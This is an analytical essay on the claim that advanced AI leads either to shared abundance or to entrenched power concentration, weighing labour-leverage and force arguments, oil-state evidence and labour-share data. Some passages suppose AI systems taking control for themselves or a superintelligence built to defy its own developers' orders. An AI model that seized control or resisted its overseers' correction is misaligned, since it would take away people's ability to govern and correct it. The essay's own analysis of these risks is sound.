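# Will advanced AI lead either to abundance or to totalitarian concentration of power? An assessment of the two-outcome model

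## What does the two-outcome claim say?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to lead to one of two futures. In one, machines produce so much that everybody lives well. In the other, a very small group uses the same machines to rule everyone else permanently. The two-outcome model is the claim that advanced AI leads to one of these futures, with very little between them. People who seem to make this claim often mean quite different things by it.

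The idea is older than today's AI systems. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, and the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) summarises his answers. He said that if machines produce everything people need, everyone can live in "luxurious leisure" so long as the owners share the wealth, or most people can end up "miserably poor" if the owners lobby successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome. In the same session he said that human-level AI would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. That is a separate claim, because it depends on whether the machines' goals match ours, whereas leisure or poverty depends on who owns machines that already follow instructions.

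The same two outcomes appear in fiction. Marshall Brain's story *Manna* is subtitled "Two Views of Humanity's Future". In the bleak half, the narrator lives in a government welfare dormitory built of cheap foamed clay. His society doesn't lack the means to build, since robots put up the building next door in a week.

More recently, the heads of AI companies have taken up the theme. In *Our principles*, a statement from OpenAI, the company he runs, Altman (2026) wrote that power in the future will rest either with "a small handful of companies" that control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work) or with people in general. Two sentences later, he added that the future "won't be all bad or all good". Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote more loosely that transformative technologies can concentrate power or broaden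 it, and that the good version will not happen automatically.

### Amodei's pair of essays

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written the most detailed descriptions of both futures, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Both essays concern what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on a task alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He avoids the more common term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, because he finds it imprecise and full of hype.

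In the first essay Amodei describes the world "if everything goes right". He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, that most diseases would be defeated, and that billions of people would leave poverty. Sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. He is most confident about medicine. He is hopeful but less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and involve many human constraints, and corruption makes the task harder still in poor countries. Output per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa against $75,000 in the United States, and he would call it a moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He sees no built-in tendency for AI to advance democracy or peace. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. The triumph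 of liberal democracy, he writes, is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join it. So even in the optimistic essay, the technology brings abundance but not freedom, which people have to fight for.

The second essay is about dangers, including a seizure of power. Amodei reasons that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI would remove that limit. He names four tools that worry him: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda fitted to each person over years, and strategic advice better than any human adviser could give. A state with these tools and a lead over every other state might establish a "global totalitarian dictatorship". The Chinese Communist Party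 worries him most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for someone in his job to include the last group.

His closing pages suggest that humanity will either build the society of the first essay or succumb to "slavery and destruction", but this reads better as a call to action than as a forecast. The body of the essay describes other possible outcomes. He sets out five kinds of risk: AI that pursues its own goals, terrorists with AI-designed weapons, the seizure of power, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects. One of the side effects he imagines is a population that lets AI direct its every move and lives comfortably without freedom. He also describes a world of several autocratic blocs, each repressing its own people and none able to conquer the others. He warns that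 he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood", though he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully.

By June 2026 he had described a future that fits neither outcome. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" that may be very hard to change, where output is enormous and a few people hold most of it.

People can disagree even about which futures count as abundance. In the first essay, Amodei suggests several economic arrangements, including one in which AI systems run a capitalist economy and give humans resources based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post by an AI safety researcher, compares this to parents rewarding and punishing their children, and considers it close to benevolent dictatorship. Amodei offered the arrangement as one guess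 among several and said they all had problems, so it would be unfair to treat it as his settled position. Still, if one reader calls a future abundance and another calls it dictatorship, the two-outcome model needs tighter definitions than it usually gets.

### What the words mean

Abundance means production large enough for everyone to have a high material standard of living, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance stays finite however sharp the growth, so somebody or something has to allocate it. "Shared abundance" therefore combines a claim about output with one about distribution, and Amodei's hypergrowth economy would make only the first true.

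Extreme power concentration means that a handful of people hold unchecked control over everyone else's future. Even a coup in a very powerful country would not automatically qualify, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs define it slightly differently in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance, and set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, that power severely disempowers a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

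That last requirement is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. If the definition includes lock-in, a worldwide tyranny that collapsed after thirty years would not count as extreme power concentration, and extreme power concentration would be permanent by definition. 80,000 Hours instead treats permanence as a probable consequence of concentration. This looser definition is more useful for testing the model because it leaves open whether such tyrannies last.

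Totalitarianism is narrower still. It is rule that admits no opposition and tries to control every part of life, and a few people could hold all the power without ruling that way. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that rulers who were certain of staying in charge would lose their rational motive for censorship and torture, though spite or fanaticism might still drive them to both. The profile gives this possibility little weight, and it is not safe to rely on. Even so, statements of the two-outcome claim tend to go from control by a few people to a totalitarian state without acknowledging that the second is a further claim.

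Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Whoever has more of it can run more copies of a model, and so has a larger workforce. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Those goals need not be good, so a drone army that obeys a dictator perfectly is aligned. Both outcomes in the model assume a fair amount of alignment, because without it the AI systems would be in charge, rather than the public or a small clique.

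### Forecast, dynamics, value

Someone who says "AI will bring either abundance or tyranny" may be making any of three claims.

The first is a forecast. If every possible future were placed along a line according to how widely people share power in it, a curve above the line could show how probable each stretch is. The forecast is that this curve is a bimodal distribution, with two peaks and a thin middle. The claim about dynamics adds that the world tends to move towards one of two outcomes and stay there, like a marble on ground with two hollows. From almost any starting place the marble rolls into one of the hollows, and a light tap afterwards does not get it out. Each hollow is an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances. The claim about value is that nearly every possible future is either close to the best achievable or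 close to worthless, and it makes no prediction about which will happen. The philosophers MacAskill and Assadi call the strong form of this view Dichotomy.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a forecaster scores the world from 0 to 100 by the percentage of adults whose cooperation its rulers need. She considers two scenarios, which she thinks are equally likely. She expects a score of about 60 if AI progress stalls, and about 10 if it continues and one company pulls far ahead. In each case she allows for an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Her overall forecast then has two sharp peaks, and a score of 35 is more than 100,000 times less likely than a score at either peak.

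Yet she has not assumed any attractors. The gap in the middle exists only because she doesn't know which scenario she is in. If a reform moved the stalled world from 60 to 50, that world might stay at 50, because nothing in her assumptions would push it back to 60 or down to 10. With attractors, the effect of the same reform would either fade or, if it were large enough, move the world to the other attractor. This matters in practice because modest improvements are worth much more if they last.

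*The future will be weirder than that*, a post about the prospects for animal welfare, makes a real forecast of this type. It allows only two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural wall or because civilisation chooses to stop, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. The post rules out a middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming carries on. The split comes from uncertainty about whether AI progress continues, and neither future is defined by who holds power.

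Conversely, neither two hollows nor the all-or-nothing view of value implies a forecast with two peaks. If everyone can see that the marble already sits deep in one of two hollows, the forecast has a single peak. It also has a single peak for someone who accepts the all-or-nothing view but is sure that humanity will get a nearly worthless future. Altman presents a sharp either/or about power but flatly denies that the future will be all good or all bad. These positions are consistent, because a person can think that control will end up either narrow or wide while expecting life under both arrangements to be mixed.

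Some other two-peaked predictions about AI resemble the two-outcome model but concern different outcomes. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes a simplified story that circulates on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. In that story, everyone dies if nobody solves alignment before a very powerful AI appears, and the result is close to utopia if somebody does. Plotted by value, these outcomes form peaks near 0% and 100%. The essay rejects this shape and puts much more probability in the middle, mainly because its author expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties, with AI improving more gradually and unevenly than the story assumes. The bad outcome in the LessWrong story is extinction rather than totalitarian rule, so a reader could accept that story without accepting the claim about abundance and totalitarianism.

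### What would have to be true

The two-outcome model, as people usually state it, is sound only if five conditions all hold. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the whole model would have about a 33% chance of being sound. The conditions are not really independent, so this figure only illustrates why finding each one plausible is not enough reason to accept the whole model.

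1. Each outcome is likely. A forecast of 97% abundance and 1% tyranny may still justify a great deal of worry about tyranny, but it has one main outcome and a tail.

2. The middle is thin. The middle consists of worlds where power and wealth are more concentrated than in a healthy democracy and less so than under a single ruling clique: oligarchies with working courts, say, or rich countries where elections still matter but a few firms usually get their way. The model needs such worlds to be improbable, or at least short-lived.

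3. Each outcome lasts. This applies to abundance as much as to tyranny. If shared abundance tended to decay into rule by a few, there would be one destination with a pleasant stop on the way to it. How long counts as lasting is a matter of choice, but "permanent" is the word that gives the claim its force, and a few decades would not earn it.

4. The two exclude each other. Here the definitions matter most. Abundance in the bare sense of huge output is compatible with rule by a handful of people, and 80,000 Hours describes a version in which most people live better than today's very richest and have no political say whatever. Anyone who wants the outcomes to exclude each other has to write the sharing of power, and not just the sharing of goods, into the good one.

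5. Together they cover nearly everything. This differs from the thin middle, which concerns worlds *between* the two outcomes. Coverage concerns worlds off to the side: AI systems that take control for themselves, a war or pandemic that wrecks civilisation, rival autocratic blocs of the kind Amodei describes, or AI progress that stalls before it makes either outcome possible.

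## Why might advanced AI concentrate power by default?

The two-outcome model needs tyranny to be likely. Many people who think it is likely say that advanced AI will concentrate power by default, meaning that this will happen if nobody deliberately tries to prevent it. This is weaker than a prediction that it will happen, because people may act to prevent it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about AI and the economy, introduces its account with the words "If we do nothing" and then rejects the idea that the outcome is inevitable.

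People already keep power in check by voting, striking, suing and breaking up monopolies. The default should include these efforts, because nobody expects them to stop, and exclude only new measures aimed at AI. So the question is whether present institutions, without reinforcement, would prevent a few people from taking control. There are two main arguments that they would not. The first concerns leverage, the power people have because rulers and owners need their work, taxes or obedience. The second concerns the force that somebody with a superintelligence could use against anyone who stood in the way.

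### The leverage argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Rulers and owners share wealth and power with ordinary people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI and robots will become able to do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to use them.
4. Once rulers and owners no longer need people, they will stop sharing, unless something else makes them.

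*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, starts with two reasons why "powerful actors", such as states and large companies, look after people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that wants more revenue builds schools, roads and courts because these make its citizens more productive. Educated citizens with fair courts can then demand more from it. Companies behave in much the same way. Silicon Valley firms have done their employees' laundry because a programmer who feels neglected can go to a competitor.

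*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people's deliberate influence on society, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the influence they have without trying. Economies, states and cultures cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to look after people reasonably well. The paper suggests that this unintended influence may be the more important kind, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even a totalitarian state depends on its security forces, who can refuse orders, as Amodei also notes, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

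Some historical evidence supports this. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to avoid riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped their factories. Weapons have also affected how widely power is shared. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. When iron later armed whole armies of foot soldiers, power spread out and economic inequality fell.

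Retired people are an exception to the first premise. Most do no paid work or fighting, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. A defender of the leverage argument could reply that their votes count only because officials and soldiers would not go along with a government that ignored them. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend more on obedience than on labour. To remove people's leverage, AI would have to replace much of the police, the army and the civil service, as well as workers in offices and factories.

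### Why AI might remove the need for people

Earlier machines changed what people did without making people unnecessary. Carvalho argues this was because industrial machines took over manual tasks that humans are not especially good at, and workers moved up to tasks that required more thought. AI takes over the thinking, and he sees few tasks left that people could learn but AI could not.

Drago and Laine make a similar point about office work. A company that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed the analysts who used them. In their imagined 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, which saves at least 80%, and keeping a human involved makes the results worse. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff, lay people off when a recession gives them an excuse, and then automate upwards through management. They call this pyramid replacement,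 and accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow it down.

People might become less useful even if AI doesn't improve. Carvalho imagines a program that has gone from beating half of human programmers to beating 85% of them, as Google DeepMind's AlphaCode did in coding competitions. A school student who hears about this has less reason to learn programming. The next group of programmers is therefore weaker, and the same program beats 95% of them. This is a conjecture, and Carvalho also cites evidence that AI currently makes customer-support staff and software developers more productive.

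Competition may push firms and governments to replace people with AI even when they would rather keep them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies that hand more decisions to AI, and states to feel similar pressure from their rivals. Rulers have a further motive to replace human officials, because AI officials they can control would not take bribes, build up a following of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

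*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. The criticism is reasonable. Building AI takes chips, power stations and customers with money to spend, so mass unemployment or political turmoil could slow the progress that caused it. People would then keep some leverage for longer than the argument implies.

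### From less leverage to less power

*The Intelligence Curse* describes how a state's financial incentives would change if AI did remove the need for most people. If the state got its revenue from AI companies, educating a child would no longer add to that revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools. A government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind one that did not.

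Carvalho extends this argument with the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to sell cars to pay for its food, clothes and household staff, and it pays several kinds of tax in the process. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots and have them grow its food on its own land. It would then have no sales for the state to tax and no workers to keep happy. GDP could shrink in this scenario, because the rich would hardly trade with anyone outside their own circle. Power would be concentrated without the enormous output that both optimists and pessimists tend to assume.

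The last premise is the weakest. Even if owners had no reason to give people anything, they would not necessarily have a reason to take everything away. If output rose tenfold, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would cost at most a tenth of it, and some owners would probably pay that out of kindness or habit. But Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could still become poor. AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary households could not afford necessities, even as entertainment became almost free. The paper also describes a milder version, in which people stay rich by today's standards but lose their say over what the economy produces.

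Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that people shouldn't trust an arrangement to last if they have no power in it. This is a good reason to fear dependence, but it doesn't show that poverty would follow quickly. The leverage argument is therefore more convincing about most people losing power than about their standard of living falling.

These writers disagree about how likely this is. Carvalho calls the outcome he describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme result, and says that AI might instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom. Drago and Laine expect the loss of leverage unless the world changes course. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

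They also disagree about who would be in charge. Carvalho expects a narrow elite, and Drago and Laine expect states and companies that humans control, at least for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which nobody may be in charge. Companies and government departments could keep running, with each AI system following its instructions, while no human could change their overall direction. Most people would lose power without any small group gaining it, so this would not be extreme power concentration.

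### How one loss leads to another

The state regulates companies, and public opinion restrains the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections, which people generally expect to correct problems, can also spread them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. An AI company with a much larger share of the economy could do the same, and favorable laws would bring it more profit to spend on influence.

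AI could replace workers, which would reduce income tax receipts just as more people need benefits. Carvalho expects governments to turn to the AI industry for revenue and to give it a say in what they finance. The government would then depend less on its citizens and have less to lose by ignoring them. Meanwhile, AI systems would produce more of what people read and watch, and provide more of their company, which may make it harder for citizens to organise. Citizens who can't organise would struggle to protect their incomes, so the process could continue.

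Harmful ideas in a culture have always needed living people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas themselves.

Some remedies could make matters worse. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everybody an income, it deals with poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer depends on them for its revenue. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, its officials gain more control over what people hear. Kulveit and colleagues call this exchange of one dependence for another "shifting the burden". All of this can happen without a conspiracy, because companies want profits, states want an advantage over their rivals, and individuals want cheap and pleasant services.

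This argument concerns the direction of the pressures, not their size, and political pressure can also run the other way. Frightened voters might elect a government that taxes or breaks up AI companies while the companies are still small enough to obey it. *The Intelligence Curse* offers one way to tell which is happening, which is to track the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies' share in rich countries approaches the levels for oil, those governments will have become much less dependent on other taxpayers.

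Cheap AI would not remove the problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it seemed possible that advanced AI would need far less money and compute than people had thought. Carvalho accepts that if anyone could run AGI cheaply, companies would have much less power to threaten customers and countries. But workers would still have to compete with the machines, however many companies owned them.

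### The force argument

The argument about force assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its controllers, that this system can defeat any opponent, including a national army, and that nobody else has anything comparable. If all of that is true, everyone else keeps their freedom only as long as the controllers allow it, regardless of what happens to jobs.

On this view, it makes no difference whether a dictatorship or a democracy builds superintelligence first. Suppose a defence laboratory in a democracy builds it and the director decides to keep it. The legislature orders the director to hand it over, and the director refuses. The head of government sends troops to seize the data centres, and the superintelligence defeats them. The constitution is unchanged, but nobody can enforce it against the laboratory.

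The director might still leave elections, courts and newspapers alone. The argument is a reason to expect extreme power concentration, but it is not by itself a reason to expect totalitarianism.

Whether advanced AI concentrates power depends a good deal on how fast it improves. Suppose that for each copy of a new system its owner runs, everyone else together runs twenty copies of the previous one. The owner would lose a fight if each new copy were a match for two old ones, but would win if each were a match for a hundred. Power could therefore stay divided if AI improved in small steps and many people had access at each step. Wide access may be harder to arrange than gradual improvement, because the best systems need expensive hardware, developers have commercial reasons to keep them to themselves, and wide distribution would also give them to criminals and terrorists.

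In April 2025, Drago and Laine wrote that they expected AI to develop gradually enough to leave several powerful actors in the world. They thought robotics would hold back the transformation of the physical world and some scientific progress would need more than fast digital work, so the first organisation to have AI improve itself would not automatically gain an enormous lead. They said they could not rule out the faster scenario.

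It also matters whether an organisation has the only superintelligence in the world or just the only one in its country. If the United States and China both had superintelligence, neither could simply give orders to the other, and a single world dictatorship would be much less likely. But one organisation within each country could still hold the only such system, and the country's citizens would be as helpless as under a global monopoly. The result could be the world of repressive blocs that Amodei describes.

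A superintelligence might also refuse to help concentrate power. Developers could train it to protect elections and civil liberties, even against their own orders. They would have to do so before they had enough power to escape supervision, perhaps under a law that opened training to public audit. But a system that nobody could persuade to stop defending democracy would also be hard to correct if its developers had given it a mistaken idea of what democracy requires.

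The force argument is more plausible if one laboratory makes rapid progress, which would leave little time for wages and tax revenues to matter. Slow progress shared among many companies and countries makes a sudden seizure of power less likely, but it gives automation time to erode people's leverage. The gradual spread of AI is therefore not an objection to the leverage argument.

### Evidence from oil states

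No government has ever been able to manage without its people, so the nearest test comes from governments that get most of their money from selling oil abroad and need only a few workers to produce it. Political scientists call these rentier states. If rulers share power because they need taxpayers, oil wealth should make countries less democratic.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that dependence on oil makes states less democratic. Ross used 2,183 yearly observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted how democratic a government was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year, and how democratic the country already was. An increase of one standard deviation in oil dependence went with a fall of 0.49 points, and a country as dependent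 as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the leverage argument, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than to the state.

The article became very influential. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, put its citations at almost 4,000.

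Ross's model predicts that the same amount of oil does less damage in a rich country than in a poor one, largely because it makes up a smaller share of the rich country's economy. He imagined a country of twenty million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. The model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per head was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. The oil would make up about 38% of the poor country's enlarged economy and about 6% of the richer one's, and the model assumes that a given degree of dependence does the same damage everywhere. The results therefore give little reason to think that a rich country would be safe if it came to rely on AI for most of its output.

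Ross also tested possible mechanisms. Taxation is the one closest to the leverage argument. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. Ross called these tests suggestive because the data were incomplete.

A bigger problem is that, according to a footnote in the article, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross compared each country only with its own past. His main result came from comparing different countries, and oil states differ from other states in many ways besides their oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the whole finding on this ground. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not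 make them more authoritarian. In many of their tests, it was associated with more democracy. But these longer periods include decades before the 1970s when foreign companies often kept much of the oil money, so rulers couldn't rely on it. Still, the evidence from oil is weak when countries are compared with their own past, and that comparison is the more relevant one for AI because the worry is that existing democracies will change when their revenue does.

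How much oil money improves people's lives also depends heavily on the ruler. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Each country had a long-serving autocrat and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share oil money when they fear for their own survival. Oman's sultan provided good public services without giving up power, so a ruler who does not need his people's taxes may still look after them.

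Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with advanced AI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Carvalho cites some existing evidence on surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases help suppress it.

### Can democracies act in time?

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with working courts and honest officials before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy since. It has put its oil money into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a similar pattern in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. Most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests a reply to the leverage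 argument. Voters, courts and constitutions could bind the state while people still have leverage, and the rules might survive after that leverage is gone.

A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, the essay's example of failure, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. A model of resource-rich regions, summarised by Princeton University, partly supports the essay. In the model, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the curse, but a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can still push a successful region into dependence that is hard to escape.

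The Norwegian state also still needed citizens to teach in its schools, staff its ministries and serve in its army after oil gave it another source of income. Its experience shows that a strong democracy can survive a large new source of revenue, but not that one can survive when the state no longer needs its citizens for anything. The oil dictatorships are an incomplete test of the pessimists' view too, because their rulers still needed guards and clerks.

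A constitution restrains a government because people enforce it. Judges rule against a minister, officials follow the ruling, and soldiers refuse to help if the minister defies it. If AI systems take over the work of officials and soldiers, somebody has to build the same restraint into those systems. A legislature may be able to do this by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders and letting several independent bodies inspect it. It could also keep humans in the posts where a refusal matters most, with some loss of efficiency.

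Carvalho proposes that competition law should limit how much economic control a company can build up, instead of looking mainly at the effect on consumers. He would also choose some legislators by lot and have other rich countries develop their own AI systems so that they do not depend on the United States. Drago and Laine want better institutions too, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutions alone will not be stable, because people may lose their leverage while still building them. Drago and Laine therefore put much of their hope in technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. They recognise that widely available AI also helps people who want to do harm, and that fear of those people gives governments a reason to centralise control again.

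The industrial revolution eventually led to universal suffrage and the welfare state, but workers won those reforms while factories and armies depended on them. If AI ended that dependence, people would have to demand protection before they felt the loss, and many may not see it coming. Carvalho reports a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

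Society would have the least time to act if one laboratory were about to build a superintelligence. A law would have to be in force, with inspectors able to check the system, before the laboratory became strong enough to ignore both. Slower automation would give voters several elections in which to respond, and falling revenue from taxes on wages or fewer human soldiers would give them some warning.

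## Does a falling labour share take power away from most people?

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of land, machines, patents and shares. Economists use it as one sign of how much a country depends on its workers. In the United States it is at a record low. If rulers and owners share power because they need people's work, this may be the start of the loss of leverage that pessimists predict. But workers can earn more while their share falls, and a country with a small labour share may still depend on them.

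### What the figures count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a US government agency, publishes the best-known figure for the labour share. It covers businesses outside farming and compares what they pay for labour with the value they add to the materials and services they buy. Labour costs include benefits, as well as an estimate for the work of self-employed people (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The rest of the value added covers profit, interest, rent, some taxes and the wear on equipment.

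The US labour share was roughly 60% to 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts it at 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% at the start of 2026. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

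Another official measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The country is on course for its first full year below 50% since records began in 1929. The two measures differ partly because this one leaves out the self-employed. If a plumber leaves her firm and does the same work for herself for the same money, employee pay falls, but the BLS figure should hardly change.

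In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) give a third set of figures, in which the labour share falls from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They attribute these figures to the BLS, but 67.8% is well above the usual range of the agency's headline series, so the two should not be combined. Comparing 67.8% in 1987 with the headline figure of 52.8% in 2026 would give a fall of 15 points, whereas the headline series alone fell by 11 points between 2000 and 2026.

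The labour share can fall while pay stays about the same. Early figures for the second quarter of 2026 show that hourly pay and benefits, after inflation, were 0.1% lower than a year earlier, while output per hour was 2.2% higher.

### How much of the fall comes from AI?

Most of the long decline happened before AI could have caused it. Autor and Kausik's numbers stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The explanations they list are earlier technology, globalisation, the growth of dominant firms, weaker unions and changes in the age of the population. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of AI's part in the fall since 2019.

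Job market data provide some indirect evidence. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, according to IANS's *US* (2026). 方 (2026) reports in *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* that American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of the year and blamed AI for 121,401 of them. In October they blamed it for only 1,265. These numbers are small for a country with about 160 million jobs, and a company may blame AI rather than admit that it hired too many people.

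AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anybody. If chip makers and data-centre owners earn huge profits, total income rises and wages become a smaller part of it. So the record low is weak evidence that AI is already making people unnecessary. Barr worries mostly about the future. He expects more of the gains to go to owners if a few companies dominate the market, though small businesses could use AI to grow if competition makes it cheap and available everywhere.

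### How wages can rise while the share falls

Economists usually study this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from given amounts of labour and capital. Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as buildings, robots and computers. The formula includes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap one for the other. If it is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 20% more machines per worker.

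Suppose the elasticity is 2 and labour has a weight of 0.6. With L for labour and K for capital, output is then

Y = (0.6√L + 0.4√K)²

With one unit of capital per worker, output per worker is 1. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is 0.6, so the labour share is 60%. If capital grows to 100 units per worker, output per worker rises to (0.6 + 4)², or 21.16, and the wage rises to 2.76. Wages are then 4.6 times as high as before, but the income of capital owners is 46 times as high, so the labour share falls to about 13%.

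If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 2, the same increase in capital would raise wages 2.7-fold and push the labour share up to 99%. Machines would be so plentiful, and so useless without workers, that their owners would earn very little from them. Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, and most other studies also find that firms can't easily swap workers for machines. Using an elasticity of 2 therefore means assuming that AI will make workers easier to replace than they are today.

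The same formula gives a rough measure of workers' leverage, which is how much output would fall in a general strike. With an elasticity of 2, output would fall by 84% if there were one unit of capital per worker, and by 24% if there were 100. Workers would be much richer in the second case, but their strike would be much easier to ignore.

A low labour share doesn't always mean that workers are weak, though. With an elasticity of 0.5 and only a tenth of a unit of capital per worker, the labour share is also 13%, because there are far more workers than machines. Workers in that economy are poor, but a general strike would stop production completely, so they would have a great deal of power if they could organise. To judge how much leverage people have lost, we would need to know why the share fell as well as how far.

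Autor and Kausik argue that a fall in the labour share would usually be good for wages. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so if automation cuts the share from 60% to 57%, wages still rise if output per hour grows by more than 5.3%. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

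For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by about 2.4%. This estimate deserves some caution because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. The logarithm of $200 is positive if the amount is written as 200 dollars, but negative if it is written as 0.2 thousand dollars. A different unit could therefore shrink the estimated effect or even reverse it.

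The result also assumes competition. Autor and Kausik accept that if labour's share falls because dominant firms overcharge customers or underpay staff, wages will probably fall too. They further accept that higher wages would not solve the political problem if workers own little of the capital.

### When AI can do every task

In the example with an elasticity of 2, more capital always makes workers more valuable, because people and machines still do somewhat different things. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, studies the case where compute can do all economically valuable work. An employer will then pay a person no more than the cost of the compute that would do the same job.

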